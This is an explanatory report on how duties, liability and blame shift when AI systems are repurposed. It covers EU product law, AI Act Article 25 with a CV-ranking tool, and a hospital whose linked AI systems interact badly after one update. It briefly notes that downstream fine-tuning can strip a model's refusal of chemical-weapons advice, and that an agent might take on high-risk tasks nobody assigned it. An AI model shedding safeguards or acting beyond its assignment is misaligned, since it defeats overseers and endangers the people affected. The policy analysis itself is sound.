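# How responsibility for AI misbehaviour shifts when downstream actors repurpose a system

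## Who builds, adapts and runs an AI system, and what responsibility means

Most AI products come from several organisations. One company trains a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or predictions. A second company adapts the model or writes software around it, and a third uses the result on its own customers or staff. Any of them can repurpose the system, which means taking it outside what its first builder made or assessed it for, by giving it a new use, training it further, connecting it to other software or selling it under another name. Repurposing is ordinary, since companies sell general models so that others will build on them.

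Repurposing makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible when an AI system misbehaves. The company that trained the model has usually never tested the changed version. The company that changed it may know little about the underlying model, and the people harmed have often dealt with neither company. Regulators have mostly started with the companies that train models, which tend to have the resources to act. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider this a sensible start but warn that it leaves a gap, because a company may train its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons and a downstream developer may then remove that refusal with further training.

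### The chain of actors

A home insurer, for example, may want to answer claims faster. The original developer is the company that trains a language model, a model that reads and writes text. A cloud firm, the hosting service, runs the model on its servers and charges for each request. A small software firm, the downstream developer, builds a program that takes a customer's letter and the text of the policy, uses the model to assess whether the policy covers the damage, and drafts a reply. The insurer buys the program and becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One of its claims handlers, the user, reads each draft and sends it. The person affected is the householder with a burst pipe who receives the letter, has never seen the program and may not know that it exists.

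In real chains, these roles can be combined or missing. Many original developers host their own models. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the software firm can run everything on its own machines, leaving no separate hosting service that might notice problems. An insurer with enough programmers could write the claims program itself and be both downstream developer and deployer. The legal labels don't match these roles exactly either. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. One chain can therefore have two providers, one of the model and one of the claims program.

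Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" a little more narrowly, to mean anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), scaffolding (software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools) or other techniques. This excludes firms that use a model without modifying it. Downstream developers exist because the original developer is unlikely to have the capacity, or the knowledge of each field, to adapt a model for many different uses. They range from individuals to large corporations, and their number is growing.

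### Ways of repurposing a system

The insurer's program could take on a new purpose in at least five ways, some of which involve no programming at all.

- A new use changes nothing technical. The insurer points the same program at travel claims, and the model receives letters of a kind on which nobody has checked its answers.
- New instructions change the text that the program puts before every request. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay as they were, but the same letter can now produce a different reply.
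- Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves. The software firm might train the model further on the insurer's past decisions, and the model may pick up habits from them that nobody intended to teach.
- Added tools connect the model to other software, so that its output becomes an action: the program pays the claim where it used to recommend payment. A model that can take actions over many steps in this way is an agent.
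- A new brand changes the name on the product. The insurer sells the program to other insurers as its own, with identical code, and buyers now look to the insurer for assurance that it works.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sorts changes to an AI system by the layer at which they occur. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The layers are the model; the surrounding system of prompts, tools and data sources; safeguards, such as input and output filters; and the human arrangements for oversight. A change to oversight alone can matter. If the insurer decides that refusals under 1,000 euros may be sent without a person reading them, the householder is less protected, even though nobody has changed the model or the program.

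A product can also change while its purpose and customers stay the same. In one of Schnurr's scenarios, the vendor of a finished product replaces its underlying general model with a newer version, which changes the product's accuracy.

Not every modification adds risk. Williams and colleagues argue that those that do either make the model more capable or weaken the original developer's safety features. Neither requires a bad motive. For example, an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can also help someone who wants to cause harm.

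### Three meanings of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim may be asking about duties, about money or about blame.

Duties apply before anything goes wrong. Someone has to test the program, write down its limits, instruct its users and monitor the results. Where the law imposes these duties, an authority can act against a company that skips them, even if no customer has been harmed.

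Liability is an obligation to pay for harm after it has happened. It often depends on fault. Since 1985, however, the EU has held producers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The EU is now extending this regime to software. Duties and liability are separate bodies of law that support each other. The European Commission explains in its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on product rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), that the prospect of paying damages gives producers a reason to comply with safety rules.

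Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly, and it usually depends on what that person knew or should have known, and what they could have done differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against conflating responsibility with liability, because asking who must compensate leaves out other things that matter, such as answerability, the obligation to explain what happened and why. For example, an insurance payout can settle a claim without anyone explaining what happened.

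The three kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose the software firm's contract requires it to test the claims program, and it tests thoroughly on the policies the insurer supplies. A year later, a claims manager with a backlog tells the handlers to stop reading drafts before sending them. The model misreads an exclusion clause, and the householder receives a refusal. The software firm fulfilled its duty to test. The insurer has to pay, because the householder's contract is with the insurer and the policy covers burst pipes. Most people would blame the manager. The original developer, whose model made the mistake, may bear none of the three kinds of responsibility, though the case would be different if it had known that the model was prone to misreading exclusion clauses and had not disclosed this.

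### Why product law puts duties on whoever changes a product

Before a manufacturer may sell a regulated product in the EU, it has to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer identifies the risks, gathers the evidence in technical documentation, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. These steps cover a particular design with a particular purpose. If somebody later rebuilds the product, the documentation no longer describes it accurately. The person who rebuilt it chose to make the change and knows about it, while the original manufacturer may not.

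EU product law accordingly treats some changed products as new ones. The test, as the Official Journal of the European Union prints it, has three criteria, and all of them must hold:

1. The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. Measured against the EU rules that apply to it, the product now poses a different kind of hazard or a greater risk than before.
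3. Someone makes the changed product available on the market, or puts it into service where the law in question covers that too.

Suppose a dealer buys hand-fed bench saws and fits each one with a motorised feeder that pushes the timber into the blade. The saw maker's risk assessment assumed that a person would push the wood and could stop at any moment. The feeder can trap a hand and keeps running when the operator lets go, which creates a new hazard. The dealer then offers the modified saws for sale, so all three criteria are met and the dealer becomes the manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. The dealer need not repeat tests on anything the feeder leaves unaffected, which might include the strength of the saw's stand, but must be able to show that it is unaffected.

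If the dealer had only replaced worn motors with newer, somewhat better ones, within the use the maker originally planned for, the work would count as repair and the duties would not shift. A modified product sold under a name other than the original manufacturer's always counts as new, and a distributor or importer who markets a product under its own name takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. Similarly, a software update counts as maintenance if it cannot affect the product's compliance, and as a substantial modification if it meets the three criteria.

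The Blue Guide also covers products that a manufacturer assembles from other products, which is how companies build much AI software. The manufacturer of the finished product is responsible for the whole. It can rely on the assessments of the parts, but a CE mark on every component does not guarantee that the combination complies.

The guide is not binding law, but the law firm Baker McKenzie calls it an important tool for authorities and companies. The 2022 edition was still the latest as of November 2025. The boundary between modification and repair remains unsettled, so the European Parliament has called for a clear, harmonised definition of substantial modification. Article 25 of the AI Act applies the concept of substantial modification to AI systems.

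A weakness of the first criterion is that it refers back to a document the original manufacturer wrote. Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice for AI providers, because the more kinds of change it covers, the fewer will later trigger a new assessment. The provider therefore partly decides in advance who will have to do the work of reassessment. General-purpose AI systems pose a bigger difficulty because they usually have no initial conformity assessment for a specific purpose against which to measure a change.

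### The cheapest preventer and the problem of many hands

Product law focuses on who made the change, while economic analysis of law starts with the cost of preventing the harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. On this view, liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it costs less than the damages.

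To take an invented example, suppose the claims program's wrong refusals do 100,000 euros of harm a year, and any one of three precautions would end them. The software firm could add an automatic check against the policy text for 20,000 a year, the insurer could employ someone to reread refusals for 60,000, or the original developer could keep retraining the model for 400,000. If the software firm is liable, it spends 20,000 and the wrong refusals stop. If the insurer is liable, it spends 60,000, unless it can pay the software firm to add the check for less. If the original developer is liable and cannot make a similar deal, it will pay 100,000 in damages rather than spend 400,000, and householders will keep receiving wrong refusals.

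If fifty software firms build on the same model and run into the same fault, their separate checks cost a million euros a year in total, while retraining the model costs 400,000. The original developer can then prevent the fault at the lowest cost. Whether prevention is cheaper upstream or downstream depends on how many firms share the problem, which no single downstream firm is well placed to know.

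It also depends on somebody being able to estimate the risk, which is difficult with AI. A downstream developer may lack the access or information needed to find the risks in its own modification, while the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues weigh three responses. Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, but there are many of them, they vary widely, and the burden would fall hardest on small firms. Lawmakers could instead require original developers to guard against later modification, but this would miss some risks and might push those developers to forbid harmless changes. Or they could clarify how existing liability law applies and issue voluntary guidance, which may be too weak. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for downstream developers where they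 can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit. Three are the habit of treating software bugs as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. The fourth, the problem of many hands, is the most relevant to a long supply chain. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility for it to any of them. Nissenbaum's cases included the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at several sites. Teams of designers, engineers and programmers produce most software, and each member may have done a defensible job on a small part. In an AI supply chain, the contributors also work for different companies,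 which may keep their work secret from one another.

Even when many parties in a chain share responsibility, one person can end up taking the blame. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, discusses what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", the position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. In the insurer's case, the claims handler, whose name is at the foot of the letter, is in that position. The essay adds that this person also corrects many of the system's errors before they do damage, and the system then gets the credit for being reliable.

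A court can order whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply to pay, without finding that anyone behaved badly. This compensates the householder but does little about the problem of many hands, because nobody has had to explain the refusal.

### Four questions for each case

Cases of repurposing differ a great deal in their facts, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did someone change? A new brand leaves the system's behaviour as it was, while fine-tuning can alter it in ways that are hard to predict. Legal tests may attach duties to either.
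2. Who carried the duties before the change, and who carried them afterwards? Duties can pass to the party that made the change, stay with the original developer or fall between the two. The original developer may not even learn that there is something to ask about: Schnurr finds no direct duty in the AI Act for a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider.
3. Who could have assessed the risk? An assessment takes access to the model, knowledge of the setting and money for testing. The insurer knows its policies and customers, the original developer knows how it trained the model, and the software firm may know only part of each.
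4. What could the original developer see or stop? The developer of a model that runs on its own servers can in principle examine requests and cut off a customer. Once it has released the parameters for download, it can do neither with the copies that others run. Hosting does not guarantee a clear view either: Schnurr notes that a provider with many customers may find it impossible to monitor every use, and that even one with few may see little of what they have built.

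## A hiring tool built on a general assistant: the EU rule that turns a user into a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act can make a company the provider of an AI system that somebody else built. Schnurr's paper illustrates this with a case that requires very little engineering. A developer trains a large language model, builds a chat assistant around it and licenses the assistant to businesses. The developer complies with the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models and does not market the assistant as high-risk, the category with the strictest product duties. One customer builds a recruiting tool on top of the assistant. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt, sends it to the assistant over the internet and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate.

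The customer has not changed the model's parameters and has added only a thin layer of software. Schnurr nevertheless concludes that the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose, regardless of how much technical work it did.

### Why ranking CVs is a high-risk use

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may be among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which span eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, expressly including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

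The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this entry to a tool much like the customer's, which compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, since the system's purpose stays the same. The Commission justifies the strict treatment on the grounds that recruitment is important as the way into the labour market and that employers have more power and information than applicants.

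Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but little influence on the outcome. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, and so is software that files the contents of CVs in a searchable database. Software that ranks candidates is not exempt, because a ranking is itself an assessment. The customer could not qualify by splitting its tool into one module that extracts skills and another that orders the candidates, since the European Commission would classify the combination as a single system. Nor can a system qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate matters such as their reliability or performance at work.

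### The three triggers

Under Article 25(1), which the Commission's help desk reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
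3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, which may be a general-purpose system, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

The branding and modification triggers apply only to systems that are already high-risk. A firm that resells the general assistant under its own name for office correspondence, or fine-tunes it for that work, sets off neither trigger, though fine-tuning that uses enough computation can bring separate duties. The CV-ranking tool falls under the third trigger.

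Under the branding trigger, a staffing agency that sells a finished CV screener under its own name can agree by contract that the vendor will keep some or all of the provider's obligations. The Act has no such provision for the other two triggers, so the customer in Schnurr's case cannot use a contract to transfer its provider status back to the original developer.

Two definitions determine the scope of the triggers. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. For the assistant, these are the original developer's documents. Once the customer builds its own tool, the customer's documents count as well, and a prompt template for ranking applicants leaves little doubt about the purpose.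 The European Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. This is stricter in one respect than the general test in EU product law, under which a changed product counts as new only if it also poses a new or greater hazard. Under the AI Act's wording, an unforeseen change of purpose is enough, so a company that repurposes a hiring screener in this way cannot defend itself by showing that the new use is no more dangerous than the old one.

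### What the new provider has to do

The customer now has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which Schnurr lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. It must also carry out a conformity assessment before using the tool, and register it in an EU database. These duties apply even if the customer keeps the tool in-house, because a company that puts a system into service for its own use is also a provider.

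This would mean, for example, testing whether the shortlists disadvantage women or older applicants, telling recruiters where the ranking is unreliable, and giving them a workable way to overrule it. No outside body would check the results first. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The company that chose to rank applicants by machine therefore certifies the ranking as acceptable itself, although a market surveillance authority can investigate later. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

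No one had these duties until the customer turned the assistant into a hiring tool. They then fell on the customer, which had chosen the new purpose. The original developer had obligations for its general-purpose model, but it had never assessed the assistant for selecting staff, and the Act did not require it to.

That choice makes sense because the customer knows which jobs it is filling and what they require, and it can test the tool on past applications whose outcomes it knows. But it does not know what data the original developer trained the model on, or whether earlier tests showed that the model favours certain names or universities. The Act therefore requires the original developer to share information, though the developer can avoid this duty.

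### Staff who only summarise CVs

In another of Schnurr's scenarios, an employer licenses the assistant for all its employees but builds nothing with it. Human resources staff still screen and rank applicants themselves. They use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of the candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the employer a provider.

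The European Commission's draft guidelines settle part of the question. They treat purely descriptive processing, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories, as preparatory work. Processing is high-risk if it can restrict an applicant's chances, for example by judging how well a candidate's experience fits the job description. Shortening every CV in the same way therefore counts as preparatory, provided that staff still read the originals. Asking the assistant to compare six candidates against the selection criteria and identify the best fit is a high-risk use.

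Many requests fall in between. A half-page summary of a four-page CV leaves out most of the content, and the assistant determines which parts. If it tends to drop voluntary work or foreign qualifications, some applicants will look weaker than they are, even though nobody has asked for an evaluation. The Commission's criterion is whether the output materially influences the decision, which is hard to establish for a summary because nobody knows what the recruiter would have noticed in the full CV.

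It can also be unclear whose purpose counts. High-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by reference to the provider's documents. If the head of recruitment circulates instructions to use the assistant to compare all shortlisted candidates, the employer has arguably given it a new purpose in writing. If three recruiters do this on their own initiative, no such document exists, although the applicants are affected in the same way. Schnurr wants official guidance on systems that gradually come to be used for high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He raises the same doubt about university teachers who have the assistant write exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand against those answers. Systems that can act on their own make the problem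 harder, since an agent might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

### Retraining, new weights and a new model

Schnurr applies the modification trigger to a different product. A retailer buys a screening system that is already high-risk. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer then also uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings.

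Promotion is a separate entry in Annex III, and Schnurr considers a move from one listed use to another substantial. The new data and the video feature may also change the system's accuracy and the risks it poses. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated all these changes, the retailer fairly clearly becomes the provider.

Schnurr's smaller changes are harder to classify, and much more common.

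In one variant, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the screener for every job it advertises, including, for example, accountants and warehouse managers. The listed use is still recruitment, and Schnurr considers the outcome ambiguous. The wording of the Act points towards a substantial modification, because the definition refers to the purpose for which the system was assessed, and an intended purpose includes its specific context. A competency profile for shop assistants is of little use for assessing accountants. But requiring a fresh assessment for every new job title would be very burdensome, so a regulator may well look for a threshold of significance that the text does not contain.

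In another case, the human resources department periodically retrains the screener on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether this makes the retailer a provider depends on what the vendor documented. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. If the vendor planned for yearly retraining and set limits on how far results may drift, the retailer does not become a provider as long as the results stay within those limits. Without such a plan, it depends on whether the drift affects compliance. The retailer can only find that out by testing, so one that does not test may become a provider without knowing it.

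The retailer might also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. Giving more weight to unbroken employment, for instance, would count against parents who took time off. The settings page suggests that the vendor foresaw adjustments, but it does not show that the vendor assessed every combination the page allows. The sensible reading is that only settings within the range the vendor tested count as ordinary use. The Act does not set out this test, and a retailer can apply it only if the vendor has disclosed the range.

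A vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in its screener may well be making a substantial modification if accuracy changes significantly, because accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements. The provision on continued learning is a poor fit for a wholesale replacement, so the vendor would do better to show that its first assessment planned for the change. Either way, the vendor remains the provider and keeps its responsibility, and the only issue is whether it has to repeat its assessment.

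The company with the CV-ranking tool is in a weaker position than the screener's vendor because the assistant's original developer decides when the model changes. After an update, the company, as provider of the tool, has to work out whether its own assessment still holds. A contract that fixes the model version or requires notice before an update would help.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance already does for medical software. He also says a periodic review could catch small updates that add up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges this would create more work for companies.

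### How the first provider leaves

When any of the three triggers applies, Article 25(2) says that the company that first placed the system on the market "shall no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system". The original developer is still the provider of the assistant that its other customers use, and keeps its obligations for the underlying model. For the CV-ranking tool, however, an authority must enforce the high-risk requirements against the company that built the tool.

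In return, the original developer must cooperate with the new provider and give it information and technical access, unless the developer "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The sentence containing this exception is badly drafted. It says that the whole paragraph does not apply, which taken literally would cancel the release as well as the duty to cooperate. But the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and handing over documents, so the legislators more likely meant to cancel only that duty.

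The exception gives the original developer a reason to forbid high-risk uses without enforcing the ban. Suppose forty of its customers build hiring tools, each paying 10,000 euros a year for the assistant, and supporting one customer through a conformity assessment costs 15,000. Supporting all forty would cost 600,000 euros, while their annual fees total 400,000. Finding them and cutting them off would lose those fees. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service, with no attempt to detect them, costs almost nothing and keeps whatever fees the customers continue to pay. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council strengthened this incentive by adding failure to cooperate under Article 25(2) to the infringements for which national authorities can impose fines.

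The developer is also unlikely to learn of a breach, since the customer has no direct duty to report what it has built. If the developer does discover a forbidden hiring tool, it can close the customer's account because the assistant runs on the developer's servers, but Article 25 does not require it to do so.

Some developers exclude hiring uses in good faith. A developer whose tests show that its model ranks people badly should forbid the use, and a customer that ignores a clear prohibition has little reason to complain when the developer doesn't help. Applicants are still worse off than if the developer had permitted the use and cooperated, because the customer now has to assess the tool and has the least information about the model inside it.

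The exclusion may also be less effective than it looks. Article 25(4) separately requires anyone who supplies an AI system or model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and assistance the supplier will give. Schnurr points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. He also asks where the prohibition has to appear and whether the supplier has to back it up with technical safeguards, neither of which the Act settles.

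### What the draft guidelines would change

The Commission's draft guidelines also address exclusions that exist only on paper, by treating some general assistants as high-risk themselves. If a provider presents its assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude the uses listed in Annex III, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant would then be high-risk before any customer used it, and the original developer would owe the full set of provider duties.

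If the original developer's terms of service forbid hiring uses but its website promotes the system by showing a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, the system would still be high-risk. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the developer's materials.

This would defeat only careless exclusions. The draft guidelines consider how the provider describes the product in its instructions, contracts, usage policies and advertising, but they do not require it to block requests to rank CVs or to check whether customers obey the prohibition. An original developer could remove every mention of recruitment from its marketing, repeat the prohibition in each document and continue to supply forty hiring tools while deliberately avoiding finding out about them.

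The draft guidelines would give developers more reason to exclude high-risk uses. Today, a developer that rules out these uses avoids the duty to cooperate. Under the draft guidelines, it would also avoid being the provider of a high-risk system for every Annex III use that its assistant could plausibly serve, from marking exams to assessing asylum applications. Few sellers of a general product would accept that burden if they could avoid it through careful wording.

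Under the combination, the duty to cooperate would also rarely apply in cases like Schnurr's. If the developer of a general assistant has not excluded high-risk uses, the assistant would already be high-risk, so the third trigger, which covers systems not classified as high-risk, would not apply. If the developer has properly excluded those uses, a customer who builds a hiring tool can still set off the trigger, but the developer owes no cooperation. The duty would apply mainly to makers of specialised products, such as a program for sorting customer complaints whose maker never thought of recruitment and so never ruled it out.

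It is also unclear who the provider is when a customer builds a hiring tool on an assistant that its developer should have treated as high-risk but did not. The phrase "has not been classified" could refer to what the developer actually did, in which case the customer becomes the provider. It could also refer to the correct legal classification, in which case the customer would not have changed the assistant's purpose and would become the provider only by rebranding or substantially modifying it. The developer would have a strong interest in the first reading, and the customer in the second.

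### Harmful uses that are not on the list

Annex III is an exhaustive list, so if a company gives an AI system a new purpose that is dangerous but unlisted, the third trigger does not apply and nobody takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.

Suppose the home insurer with the burst-pipe claim had built its claims program directly on a general assistant and let the program refuse claims. The insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so it would not apply to a decision on damage to a house. The insurer would have changed the assistant's purpose as thoroughly as the company that ranks CVs, and a wrongful refusal could harm a householder more than a missed interview harms an applicant. Article 25 would still not change any party's status. Other rules, including contract law and the Act's prohibitions on certain practices, might help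 the householder, but no one would have to carry out a conformity assessment.

A closed list lets companies look up whether the strict rules apply to them, and it leaves most uses of AI in the eight areas free of those rules. Its drawback is that somebody has to notice a harmful new use before it can be added. The European Commission has to review the list every year and can add or remove uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions are met.

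### When the rule applies

None of this binds the company with the CV-ranking tool yet. The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement authorities. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

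The European Commission also missed the legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for its classification guidelines, which the law newsletter datalawgy (2026) mentions in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It published a draft more than three months later, on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were therefore still a draft in late July, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

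The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines and gave no date for them. Schnurr wrote in June, hoping to influence them. The guidelines are the natural place to settle the cases of the summarised CVs, the settings page and the exclusion clause.

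Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the Act's high-risk rules take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If one unit meets that deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A private company that starts using its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that introduces an identical tool of its own in January 2028 would need one. The first company would lose this exemption if it significantly changed the tool's design, which recital 177 of the Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This gives the company a reason not to redesign the tool, even if doing so would make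 the rankings fairer.

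## A hospital with AI from four vendors: whether the party on the spot can assess the risk

Schnurr also describes a large hospital where it is harder to find a change that an authority could point to than it was at the company with the hiring tool. The hospital has bought four AI systems from four vendors to support its surgical patients. Each vendor has assessed its own system for a defined purpose, and each system performs acceptably by itself. The hospital's clinical information system passes the output of one to the next. Under the AI Act, the vendors are providers and the hospital is a deployer.

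### One recalibrated score

- System A estimates, before surgery, a patient's risk of dying within 30 days or having a major complication.
- System B is part of the anaesthesia workstation. It suggests drug doses during the operation, and its suggestions are more cautious for patients whom System A has rated high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tight alarm thresholds for patients in System A's high-risk class and loose ones for the low-risk class, which spares the nurses false alarms.
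- System D helps staff to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

Vendor A then releases a routine update that recalibrates the score on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so by itself it probably isn't a substantial modification. Nobody changes the other three systems, but Systems B and C now receive scores with a different distribution from the one their vendors tested them on, and System C may perform worse as a result.

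A better score can lead to worse care, as in this invented example. Suppose the old version of System A overstated the danger for patients over 80, so that only 50 of every 1,000 patients in the low-risk class were over 80. The new version corrects this, raising the number to 250. In this class, 4% of the younger patients and 8% of the older ones deteriorate on the ward. System C's loose threshold catches 90% of the younger cases but only 60% of the older ones, whose heart rate and temperature rise less. The update therefore increases the number of deteriorating patients System C misses per 1,000 low-risk patients from about 5 of 42 to 11 of 50.

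The same patients may also get less cautious dosing advice from System B, and System D may recommend an ordinary bed for someone who would previously have gone to intensive care. Vendor A's measurements show an improvement. Vendor C has changed nothing and may not know that Vendor A has. The hospital sees a few more emergencies on the ward, which staff could easily attribute to a bad winter.

Schnurr finds it unclear where the substantial modification is in such a case, and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their products. In ordinary product law, whoever assembles a finished product from parts is responsible for the whole product. One could argue that the four linked systems form a new system, and that the hospital, having put it into service, is its provider. The hospital would then need a conformity assessment for software that it did not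 write and cannot inspect.

The more natural reading is that the hospital remains a deployer, with the lighter duties of Article 26. It has to follow the vendors' instructions, monitor the systems, report risks and ensure that input data under its control suit the system's purpose. A risk class that the hospital passes from one vendor's product to another's might count as such data, but the Act does not settle the point. Article 72 requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems "where relevant". Vendor C therefore has to look for this problem, but most of the evidence is inside the hospital.

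### Local knowledge and model knowledge

The hospital knows its patients and can count how many are over 80. It knows its workflow, such as whether the night nurses silence System C during the drug round or the anaesthetists have stopped reading System B's advice. Only the hospital knows fully which systems feed which others. Its records also show patient outcomes, including who died and who went to intensive care.

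The hospital lacks knowledge of the models. It doesn't have vendor A's training data for the score, and it may never learn which weaknesses the vendor found in testing and decided to tolerate. It also can't easily experiment. To find out how System C treats the reclassified patients, somebody has to run their records through System C away from the live ward, and the buyer of a finished medical product may have no way to do that.

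The vendor can also draw on more cases than a small hospital can. A hospital that performs 400 major operations a year, with a death rate of 2%, has eight deaths, far too few to show whether the score is wrong for people over 80. A vendor with 200 such customers could learn from 1,600 deaths a year if the hospitals sent it their outcomes.

Which kind of knowledge matters more depends on the fault. If System A misreads a laboratory unit, the vendor can find the error without visiting any hospital. If the score is sound but the ward has too few nurses to answer the alarms, only the hospital is likely to notice. Assessing the drift in System C takes both kinds of knowledge, because someone has to know that the score changed and someone has to know what the score is used for.

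*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes lists of what a supplier might have to disclose so that the provider of a high-risk system can meet its duties. The table applies these lists to the hospital, treating vendor A as a supplier to vendor C, and adds what the hospital would have to contribute.

| Duty | What vendor C needs from vendor A | What the hospital has to add |
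|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The score's intended purpose, the risks found, the countermeasures taken and the scope of testing | Which staff and systems use the score, and for what |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The content and quality of the training, validation and test data, known gaps, and results of bias tests | How its own patients differ from those in the data |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies between settings and over time, what makes it worse, known vulnerabilities, and updates | Outcomes for its patients, broken down by age and other characteristics |
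| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Notice of significant changes, new risks and newly found limitations | Alarm rates, advice that staff overrode, and the date of each update |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | Incidents connected with the score, including those in other products that use it, and any fixes or recalls | What happened on the ward, and when |

How a supplier shares information matters as much as what it shares. Schnurr distinguishes information sent unprompted from information given on request. Requests work when a provider knows what to ask, for instance after an incident. They would not have helped vendor C, which did not know about the update.

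Schnurr also recommends that information be passed along existing contracts, from each supplier to its direct customer, because a provider may not know who its more distant suppliers are. In this case, vendors A and C have contracts with the hospital but not with each other. A notice about the recalibration would reach vendor C only if someone in the hospital read "improved accuracy for elderly patients" in a release note, realised that the ward alarm depends on the score, and passed the notice on.

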